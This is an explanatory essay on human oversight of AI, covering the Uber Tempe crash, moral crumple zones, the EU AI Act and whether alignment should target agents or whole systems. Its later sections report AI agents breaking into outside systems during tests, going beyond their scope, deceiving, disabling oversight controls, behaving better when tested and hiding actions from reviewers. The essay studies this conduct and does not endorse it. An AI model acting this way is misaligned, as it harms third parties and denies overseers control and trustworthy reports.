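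The researchers then made Leela and the opponent stronger while leaving Maia the same. Once the partners were very unequal, neither manager could get better results from the team than Leela got alone. A manager that could look ahead to see how each choice would turn out still found useful moves from Maia, but a real player can't do that. As with Xu and colleagues' questions, nobody could tell when the weaker partner was right.

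Real chess seems to have followed the same course. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) recounts Kasparov's observation that as programs improved, the human role shrank from setting strategy to "quality control". Correspondence players, who can spend days on a move and consult engines freely, now draw nearly all their top games. On a chess forum, Milos (2021) predicted in *Correspondence ICCF Champion Vs Top Engine ?* that if a correspondence champion with an engine played 100 games against the best engine alone, all would be draws.

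That is one person's opinion, and good direct tests are scarce. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) surveyed 84 recent chess studies and found human-AI collaboration among the less explored subjects. But a person now very likely adds little or nothing to the strength of a top engine. If both sides play almost perfectly, a better partner would also make no visible difference to the results.

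### What accuracy tests leave out

People don't decide what the task should be in any of these experiments. The researchers supply a question with a known answer, or a game with fixed rules, and measure who does best. In real work, choosing the task can be the most important part. People make most of the planning decisions in coding sessions with AI, and those who know the subject get more out of those sessions. A town council deciding whether to build a road doesn't need to forecast traffic better than an AI, because the forecast can't settle whether less noise is worth a longer journey. This is a strong reason to let people set a system's goals, but not to make them approve every answer.

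Accuracy tests also count all errors equally and are usually too short to include a rare disaster. Suppose an AI system causes one disaster in every 100,000 decisions. A supervisor prevents half of these disasters but introduces a minor mistake in one decision out of every 1,000. Over 100,000 decisions, she adds an average of 100 minor mistakes and prevents half a disaster, so she would lower the system's accuracy score. She is still worth having if a disaster is more than 200 times as bad as a minor mistake, as it easily could be in a power station or an aircraft.

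The weak point in this defence is the assumption that she catches half. People are worst at noticing events that hardly ever happen, so her success rate will probably fall as the system improves. That rate is also hard to measure, because a company might wait years for enough real failures. Bainbridge thought adding artificial failures to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because the operators would stop trusting the system. She recommended simulators instead, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen.

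People might also learn to work with AI over time, but most experiments give them little chance to do so. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study was a single session of about 30 questions with no practice. Participants received the right answers afterwards in only 10 of the 74 studies, so in the others they had little way to find out when the AI was reliable.

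Synergy tended to be higher in the studies that gave this feedback (*g* = 0.12) than in those that did not (*g* = −0.17), although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (*g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). An explanation may make an answer more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people need to see some of those answers turn out wrong before they know which explanations to doubt. But none of the studies deliberately varied the feedback, so some other difference between them could be responsible.

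Learning may have a limited effect. Berger and colleagues found that, in the few studies with data on each question, people given informative feedback learned to follow an AI that was better than they were. This stops them from overriding its right answers, but someone who always follows the AI can only match it. To do better than the AI, people have to learn where it fails, which is hard in many jobs because they find out the right answer months later or never.

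Over time, learning to rely on a machine could make it harder for people to keep the skills needed to take over from it. Bainbridge suggested that operators might control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. In a self-driving taxi, the safety driver would drive for part of each day. If the software drives more safely, passengers would accept a little extra risk on ordinary trips so that the safety driver is ready for an emergency.

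## Who answers for a failure when human roles are scattered?

Companies may also keep people in a system, whether or not they improve its accuracy, because somebody has to answer for its failures. That can mean explaining what went wrong, paying for the damage or accepting punishment. A machine can at most help with the explanation, because it has no money of its own and prison would not punish software that its owner can copy and restore.

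This human role may therefore outlast the others, since better engineering can't remove it without a change in the law. A legislature could allow an AI to hold money and pay damages, much as it already treats companies as legal persons. But somebody would have to supply the money, and victims would probably still ask who had built the machine and put it to work. It is harder to decide who should answer for a failure when dozens of people each did a small part of the work.

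### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as its safety driver. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software first detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away, but it never identified her as a pedestrian.

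| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | It reclassifies her as an unknown object and predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
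| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around, and holds off braking |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer away |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where that object had been. It therefore kept treating Herzberg as something new instead of a person steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to consider that a pedestrian might be jaywalking. Yet Uber knew jaywalkers were a hazard, because it trained its safety drivers to look out for them.

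Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software waited one second before braking hard. This gave it time to check the hazard, or the safety driver time to take over, but it didn't alert her when that second began. If it was then too late to avoid a crash, the software slowed the car only gently, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

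Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates somewhat how well the Volvo system would have performed.

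Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the impact. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of her driving time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB says she had put the phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Her lawyers gave a different account, according to the public radio report *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (NHPR, 2023). They said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone, so in both accounts she was not watching the road.

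### Uber's part in the crash

In autumn 2017 Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The second person had used a laptop to record unusual events and mistakes by the software. Uber decided that a simpler tablet would let the driver do both jobs, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the driver more to do and removed a second observer.

Each Uber test car had a camera pointing at the driver, but the company rarely checked the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on using phones, then retrained nine and fired the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Its self-driving unit had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road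 tests.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The board does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

Even so, the board's own evidence makes its ranking of the causes debatable. The board calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully because it usually works. If distraction is typical, a company that employs hundreds of safety drivers should expect some of them to look away. Uber's design had too few safeguards to protect a pedestrian when that happened.

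### The prosecution of the safety driver

Yavapai County's prosecutors took the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had a potential conflict of interest. In March 2019 they announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the prosecutors gave no further explanation. *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley, 2019) reported law professor Bryant Walker Smith's caution that the decision did not exonerate the company.

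Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. A prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only". NHPR calls the crash the first fatal collision involving "a fully autonomous car", which is hard to reconcile with a case that depended on a person's duty to take over.

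The operator was the only person to receive a criminal sentence for the crash, but Uber settled with Herzberg's family, lost permission to test in Arizona and changed its software. When Uber simulated the crash with a version of the software from that September, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her.

### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person, usually the nearest operator, takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technology, despite having had only limited control over what happened.

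Her example of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, fits this description well. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators had to judge from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that led to the shutdown. Yet within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a headline.

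Elish opens her paper with the Tempe crash, which fits her argument less neatly. Vasquez couldn't shorten the braking delay, turn on the Volvo's own brakes or bring back the second operator, but she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. She was already streaming a show when the car reached the public road, so she hadn't simply tired of a dull task. She deserves some blame, but it was unfair that the criminal case stopped with her, because managers at Uber had much more control over the system.

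Companies are sometimes held responsible too. In Elish's other main example, Air France Flight 447, early coverage focused on the pilots, but Airbus and Air France were convicted almost 17 years after the crash. In a driverless taxi, the nearest person may be a remote assistant, such as the worker who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. A company could easily blame that answer instead of the software that required human help.

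### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand in the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics feared that machines would kill people and nobody would be responsible. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turn the phrase into two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
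- **Tracing:** someone can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in designing or operating it, who understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a person to operate the controls. A lift that stays still because someone is standing in the doorway meets both. It responds to a reason everyone has, and an engineer who understands the door sensor can answer for it.

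The car in Tempe failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved had an overwhelming reason to want it not to hit anyone, wherever they crossed. The software responded to that reason only when pedestrians behaved as its designers had expected, and by building in a one-second delay, the designers gave too much weight to avoiding false alarms. The safety driver's job was to respond when the software did not. Uber could argue that this made her part of the system, but the system then tracked people's reasons only while she was paying attention.

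The tracing condition gives a more awkward result, because it might point to people whom prosecutors did not charge. Vasquez was in a position to act, but she received no signal that the software was holding off braking. The engineers who designed the delay understood it, but they weren't in the car. The condition requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain, so an engineer or manager at Uber might satisfy it. It is a good test of whether anyone could answer for a system, but it doesn't settle how to divide the blame.

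### Article 14 and Green's objection

European law relies heavily on human overseers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

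These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. Article 14 would not directly cover a car like Uber's, because the EU regulates vehicles separately.

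Ben Green objects to this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that such policies assume people can oversee the algorithms, though the evidence suggests they often can't. Oversight can then do harm by giving an agency an excuse to use a bad system and somebody else to blame for the results. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote his description of these policies as "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms".

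Suppose a welfare office's software recommends 200 decisions to one caseworker in an eight-hour day, which leaves her less than two and a half minutes for each. Because she signs them, it looks as if a person considered every case, and she may take the blame for a wrongful refusal she had no time to discover.

Experiments have found that people are bad at correcting AI systems, which supports Green's premise. Article 14 partly addresses his objection by requiring effective oversight and mentioning over-reliance. But it sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, so a company might try to comply with little more than a stop button and a training course.

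Green would not let agencies adopt an algorithm until they show evidence that their proposed oversight works. This seems clearly better and need not be difficult. The welfare office could give its caseworkers 100 old cases containing ten known mistakes, allow them the usual time, and count how many of the mistakes they find.

His objection applies less to the power to stop a system altogether, because a caseworker who can't spot one wrongful refusal may still notice that refusals have tripled in a week.

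### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean making an AI system look safe by mentioning a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person does. They model the word on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how good their products are for the environment. The SEC accused Nate and Presto of doing roughly the opposite by hiding human workers.

Part of the trouble is that the word "loop" has two meanings. In engineering, a control loop carries measurements to a controller and instructions back to the machine. But a colleague who keeps you "in the loop" only gives you information. "In the loop" can therefore describe both an operator who approves every action and a manager who reads a weekly summary.

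The law can also reward companies for leaving human roles vague. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". A company that adds a human reviewer may therefore weaken the legal position of the people its system judges. Britain's data protection regulator insists that human input be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues complain that suppliers and researchers rarely explain how to achieve this.

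Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the person has on decisions, and whether any research supports the answer. They do not measure how common humanwashing is, but they propose surveys that would record how often people override AI systems, which is one measure of a person's effect. An override rate near zero would look suspicious, but it could also mean that the AI is nearly always right, so it needs to be compared with the AI's known error rate.

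### The accountability theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a more radical argument. They set out to prove that once AI agents in a group are autonomous enough, nobody can divide responsibility for some outcomes acceptably. They define an acceptable division by four conditions:

- Only those whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility.
- Nobody's share is greater than the probability they could have given the outcome, based on what they did and knew.
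- At least one person or agent has more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies when people and AI agents influence each other in a loop, as when traders react to software that is reacting to them. Its autonomy score for each agent is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

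Let *a* be the lowest score among the AI agents in the loop. Under the model's assumptions, the loop has some outcomes that no member can foresee with a probability above 1 − *a*. If the loop has *n* members, their shares can add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). This total is less than 100% whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, the level that Tibebu and Shemtaga call the accountability horizon.

For example, in a loop of three members with *a* = 0.7, each can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, which leaves 10% unassigned. At *a* = 0.6, they can bear up to 120% in total, so there is no gap. There is also no gap if people review the AI's output but the AI doesn't adapt to their responses, because then there is no loop. Oddly, scattering roles among more people makes it easier to assign all the responsibility in this model, because each extra person can take a share. The horizon rises from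 0.5 for a loop of two to 0.9 for a loop of ten.

The proof assumes that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of following human wishes and acting on private information. It also assumes that the loop settles into a stable state, that the pattern of who influences whom stays fixed, and that anyone who affects an outcome can foresee it to some extent. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that small departures from the mixture would shift the result only slightly. They ran the model on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but acknowledge that this tests its consistency and not whether it describes real organisations.

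The biggest weakness is the condition about foreseeability. Suppose a drunk driver, with no AI involved, has a 1% chance of killing someone on her way home, and does. The condition limits her to 1% of the responsibility, and nobody else may be responsible for the other 99%. The four conditions can therefore fail for an ordinary road death, so their failure doesn't show that autonomous AI is the cause. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below the horizon only by assuming that the members' probabilities add up to at least 100%.

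The proof also concerns outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect. In real accidents, someone outside the loop usually can. Uber's managers, for example, decided how many people would be in the car.

The law doesn't have to accept these conditions either. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves mention joint and several liability, which lets a court hold each defendant liable for an entire harm when it can't divide the harm among them. Under strict liability, a company can owe damages even if it was not at fault. Victims could be compensated under rules like these however autonomous the agents were. Criminal punishment is more difficult, because courts usually require a person or company to be at fault. If a highly autonomous group of agents caused a death, a company might therefore have to pay damages even though nobody deserved to go to prison.

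## Should alignment aim at the agent or at the human-machine system?

Better driving software could have saved Elaine Herzberg's life, and so could a second person in the car or a manager who checked the camera footage. Alignment researchers can likewise choose to work on the machine or on the people and institutions around it. If they aim at the agent, they try to give it goals and habits that lead it to do what people intend, wherever it runs. If they aim at the human-machine system, they arrange the agent, its users and the institutions around them so that the people affected get results they would accept.

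Aligning the agent usually helps align the human-machine system, and vice versa, but an obedient agent can still serve a harmful organisation. Suppose a lender tells an agent to find the borrowers who are least likely to read the small print and offer them its most expensive loans. The agent does exactly what the lender intends, hides nothing from it and would stop if told to, but the borrowers would have been better off if the agent had been less competent.

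A flawed agent can also be safe if the procedures around it are good. Suppose a hospital's agent copies prescriptions into patients' records and gets one dose in fifty wrong. If a pharmacist compares every entry with the original, and the agent can't dispense anything itself, patients may come to no harm.

### Safety outside the model

An agent aligned with everyone's interests might refuse the lender. But it can refuse only if it can detect that a request is harmful, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that it often can't. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. The text may look like ordinary business. The harm lies in the linked page, and the model may write the text without access to that page. They concluded that defences against misuse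 belong mainly outside the model, such as in email filters.

This argument is convincing for a chatbot that writes one email, but less so for an agent that builds the linked page and sends the messages itself, because the agent sees much more of the evidence. But a criminal could still split up the job. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a hypothetical small hacking group that meets software it doesn't know. An AI system explains how the software is organised, interprets some logs and adapts a piece of code, all of which honest engineers ask for every day. Together, these permissible answers may enable an attack that the group would otherwise have abandoned.

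Harm can also arise without anyone intending it. Großmann draws on research into sociotechnical systems, which holds that nobody can understand a technology apart from the social setting it works in. One of his examples is software that forecasts where crime will happen. Police patrol the areas it predicts and so record more crime there. The software learns from those records and sends even more police to the same areas. Ensign and colleagues showed in 2018 that this loop can run out of control even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Making the software follow instructions more closely would not help, because it is already doing what the police asked.

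### When aligned agents work together

Großmann claims that alignment does not "compose", meaning that well-aligned parts need not make a well-aligned whole. He cites Shen and colleagues (2026), who compared single agents with organisations of several agents, all built from models trained to follow the written principles Anthropic uses for Claude. The organisations met business goals more effectively but followed the ethical principles less well.

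In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent noted that this was outside the intended scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The other agents' conduct seems to have made it easier for that agent to continue. But a better-aligned agent would have stopped anyway, so the case supports aiming alignment at both the agent and the human-machine system.

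Großmann accepts that none of the experiments he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The experiments are good evidence that today's safety training doesn't reliably carry over to groups, but they can't rule out that other training would.

He also argues that alignment cannot be solved. Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can check every sufficiently complex program for properties like alignment across all possible inputs. Even rare failures add up, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail 1,000 times a day if people use it a billion times a day.

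These are good reasons to distrust a one-off certificate of alignment, but they don't favour the system over the agent. Nobody can prove that a hospital or a company will behave well in every circumstance either, and organisations have more failures in total as they grow. Großmann calls alignment an important form of risk control and accepts that narrow versions of the problem may be solvable.

He prefers the definition in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers. It defines value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents" that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups. Unlike a fixed target, this allows for values that change. But a developer can't test a process before release, and somebody still has to decide whether a particular agent is fit to take part in it.

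### Calls to keep people involved

Several papers from 2025 argue that people are needed around AI agents because the agents have weaknesses. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people rise with a system's autonomy, because people give up some control with each increase.

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) take a similar position and set no time limit on it, because they think some of their twelve arguments will never expire. They define fully autonomous AI as AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight, so their conclusion still allows machines to carry out a given task unaided. They leave developers to decide what responsible oversight involves, which is the hardest part. Some of their own evidence suggests that oversight depends on the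 agent. They cite experiments in which leading models, after being strongly prompted to pursue a goal, tried to disable the controls meant to oversee them.

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the most flexible version of the argument in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*. They want developers to prioritize human-agent systems over autonomous agents. They define a system's usefulness as *U* = *V* × *S* − *C*ₕ − *C*ₑ, where *V* is the value of a successful task, *S* is the success rate, *C*ₕ is the cost of the people involved and *C*ₑ is the cost of errors. The best amount of human involvement is whatever makes *U* largest.

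Suppose, with made-up figures, that a task is worth $100. An agent working alone succeeds 80% of the time and its errors cost an average of $30 per task, so *U* is $80 − $30 = $50. A reviewer who costs $20 per task raises the success rate to 95% and cuts the cost of errors to $5, so *U* rises to $95 − $20 − $5 = $70. Now suppose a better agent working alone succeeds 97% of the time and its errors cost $4, so *U* is $97 − $4 = $93. If the reviewer raises this agent's success rate to 99% and cuts the cost of errors to $1, *U* falls to $99 − $20 − $1 = $78.

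Zou and colleagues concede this, and expect the best level of human involvement to fall as AI improves. So their argument is about the order in which to do things. It also depends on reviewers improving results, which they often don't do when the AI is better than they are.

They add that keeping a person in the system makes accountability clearer, since the law can often treat the operator as the responsible party. That is true, but treating the operator this way is also how the operator becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

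### The limits of human review

The case for aiming alignment at the agent starts from the fact that agents can work much faster than people can check. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its actions, and people can review 1,000 actions a day and catch 80% of the errors in what they review. If the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, it makes 10 errors, the reviewers catch 8, and 2 remain.

If the agent takes 100,000 actions a day, it makes 1,000 errors. A random sample of 1,000 actions contains only about 10 of those errors. The reviewers still catch 8, so 992 remain. The table shows what different improvements achieve at that scale.

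| At 100,000 actions a day | Errors made | Errors reviewers see | Errors caught | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 992 |
| Random review, twice the reviewers | 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 984 |
| Random review, half the error rate | 500 | 5 | 4 | 496 |
| Aimed review that covers half the errors | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 600 |
| Aimed review, half the error rate | 500 | 250 | 200 | 300 |
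| Perfectly aimed review | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

With random review, doubling the number of reviewers barely reduces the errors that remain, while making the agent twice as reliable removes half of them. Review catches far more errors when it targets doubtful actions. If a warning system can pick out 1,000 actions that include half of all the errors, the same reviewers leave 600 errors instead of 992. To match the effect of halving the agent's error rate, about 630 of the 1,000 actions they review would have to be errors, compared with 10 in a random sample.

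Halving the agent's error rate halves the number of errors left after review, as long as the warning system flags the same share of them. Flagging a larger share also helps, but it can't eliminate the remaining errors because reviewers miss 20% of the errors they are shown.

The table counts all errors equally, which makes review look worse than it is. When Anthropic studied its customers' agents, about 0.8% of their actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, 100,000 actions would include 800 irreversible ones, and the reviewers could check every one. If the agent errs in 1% of those too, it makes 8 irreversible errors a day, and the reviewers catch all but one or two. About 992 errors would still remain in total, but somebody could undo nearly all of them.

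Targeted review, though, depends on choosing the right actions to check. An agent's confidence may be a poor guide, since the small OpenAI model that Xu and colleagues tested was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. An agent that wanted to hide an action would also try to make it look routine.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a targeted search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the real internet. The first search covered about 141,000 records and found three incidents. It missed some records that also involved internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident in those while preparing records for METR.

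The company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude looked more closely at the 9.2 million that had them. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. One person working full-time would need more than 70 years to spend even a minute on each of those 9.2 million records. At this scale the reviewer is therefore also an AI, and people have to trust its alignment too.

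### What an agent does unwatched

People also can't check work they can't follow, and automatic checks like Lean's help only where software can recognise success. As agents take over more of the work, more of what they do goes unobserved, and their behaviour then depends on their own dispositions.

A security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, shows how much those dispositions can matter. The institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately gave the model internet access and ran the test without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

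One argument for aiming at the system is that the institute could have prevented all nine cases by leaving the internet disconnected. It no longer provides access by default in such tests, which was probably the quickest fix. But most agents need internet access to be useful, so isolation can't be the general solution. An agent that reliably stayed within its instructions would have been safe with or without access.

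OpenAI recently shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October 2026, because of how the model tended to behave. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports that OpenAI had designed it to perform more complex tasks without human assistance. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

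OpenAI could have tried to release the model with closer monitoring. Its decision suggests that it did not think monitoring would make up for those faults, which are particularly damaging to oversight. A supervisor can work with an agent that makes many honest mistakes and asks when it is unsure, but she can do much less with one that misreports its work, however good her procedures are. Still, OpenAI was able to stop the release because it had a standard, a set of tests and people with the authority to cancel a launch, all of which belong to the human-machine system and not to the model.

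Passing such tests is weaker evidence than failing them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers an earlier model, cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Aligning only the agent therefore means relying on evidence that could miss the most serious problems.

### Why METR judged Anthropic's risk to be low

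Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines the two approaches. Some of its claims are about the company's models, for instance that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to Anthropic. Others are about the safeguards around the models, such as monitoring and restricted access. Anthropic considers these safeguards "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment it knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown. By Anthropic's account, the safeguards are therefore least dependable when its work on the model has failed most badly.

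In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

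The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto the review's publication, although it made no redactions. Even so, the finding is a problem for supporters of both targets. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, that protection weakens as the model becomes more capable. Alignment or safeguards will then have to provide the protection, and METR's reviewers did not think Anthropic had shown that either was ready to do so.

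### Why institutions serve people

The strongest long-term argument for aiming at the system is that perfectly obedient agents might not be enough to keep institutions serving people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and competition will push them to replace people with AI.

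This can happen even if every agent does exactly what its company or ministry asks, and no AI deceives anyone or seizes power. Power lost in one area can also lead to losses in another, since a company that no longer needs workers could spend its profits on lobbying for laws that suit it. The lender's agent is a small example of this problem, because it faithfully serves an institution whose interests differ from those of the people it deals with.

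The history of oil-rich states gives the argument some support. Governments that live on oil revenue depend much less on their taxpayers, and many give their citizens little say. Norway is an exception, but it was already an established democracy when it found oil. This suggests that institutions can keep serving people they need less if those people secured their rights beforehand. Pensioners are another exception. Governments spend heavily on them even though most no longer work, but pensioners can vote and have families who care about them.

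Economic need is only one reason institutions serve people. *Gradual Disempowerment* could answer that the other reasons may weaken too, because votes matter less if AI shapes what voters believe or if officials can ignore voters without fearing a strike. It is hard to say how likely this is, since no society has ever been able to do without most of its people's labour.

The argument also depends on whom the agents obey. If only large institutions had capable agents, obedience would add to those institutions' power. If everyone had an agent working for them, these agents could read proposed laws, notice when a policy would harm their users and help them organise against it. That would not guarantee a good outcome, but it means decisions about the agent's alignment also affect the long-run problem.

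### A model of human and AI evolution

*Gradual Disempowerment* is about institutions that stop depending on people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to study what happens when AI itself no longer needs people. They treat families of AI models as lineages that compete to replicate, and ask when this competition would favour lineages that help people.

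In each generation, which is one cycle of training and release, a copy either provides a service to people, which takes a fraction *c* of the resources it would otherwise use to make more copies, or keeps everything for copying. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour aligned and the second self-directed. Occasionally a failure hits every copy in a lineage at once, for instance because they share a flaw, and the copies then need somebody to restore them.

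People prefer to restore copies that have helped them, but they sometimes misjudge which ones did. Alignment therefore works like insurance for a lineage, which gives up some growth in normal times but loses less when a shared failure occurs. Help that benefits everyone is not enough to give a lineage this advantage, because its rivals would also benefit from a richer human society without giving up any growth.

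If people offer only restoration, the share of aligned behaviour that competition favours is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *k*)/(2*s* − 1)

where *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, *s* is how often people judge a copy correctly, and *k* is the lineage's capacity to restore itself divided by people's capacity to restore it. The share can't go below zero or above one. The table gives the result when the chance of failure is 2% and helping costs 10%.

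| How often people judge correctly | AI's capacity to restore itself, compared with people's | Share of aligned behaviour favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 95% | None | 15% |
| 85% | None | 0% |
| 100% | One tenth | 10% |
| 100% | One quarter | 0% |

In this example, alignment disappears if people judge correctly less than about 86% of the time, no matter how much the AI depends on them. It also disappears if the AI's capacity to restore itself exceeds about a fifth of theirs, no matter how well they judge.

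Neither condition is stable. Lineages can put resources into restoring themselves, and once this protects them more efficiently than helping people does, competition abruptly shifts to self-restoration. Even if they don't, a growing number of copies has to share a limited amount of human help. Judging AI also takes effort, and people who don't bother still benefit from the AI that others have kept well behaved. If they benefit equally, the model predicts that the careful judges will die out.

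In the model, people do better if they also reward helpful AI in normal times. Full alignment wins if the reward, adjusted for errors of judgement, makes up for the resources the AI loses by helping. If people judge correctly 95% of the time and helping lowers a copy's yield by 10%, the reward would have to be about 11% of the copy's normal yield. This works even if the AI can restore itself. But people would need to keep control of enough resources to provide the reward, which would become harder as AI came to run more of the economy.

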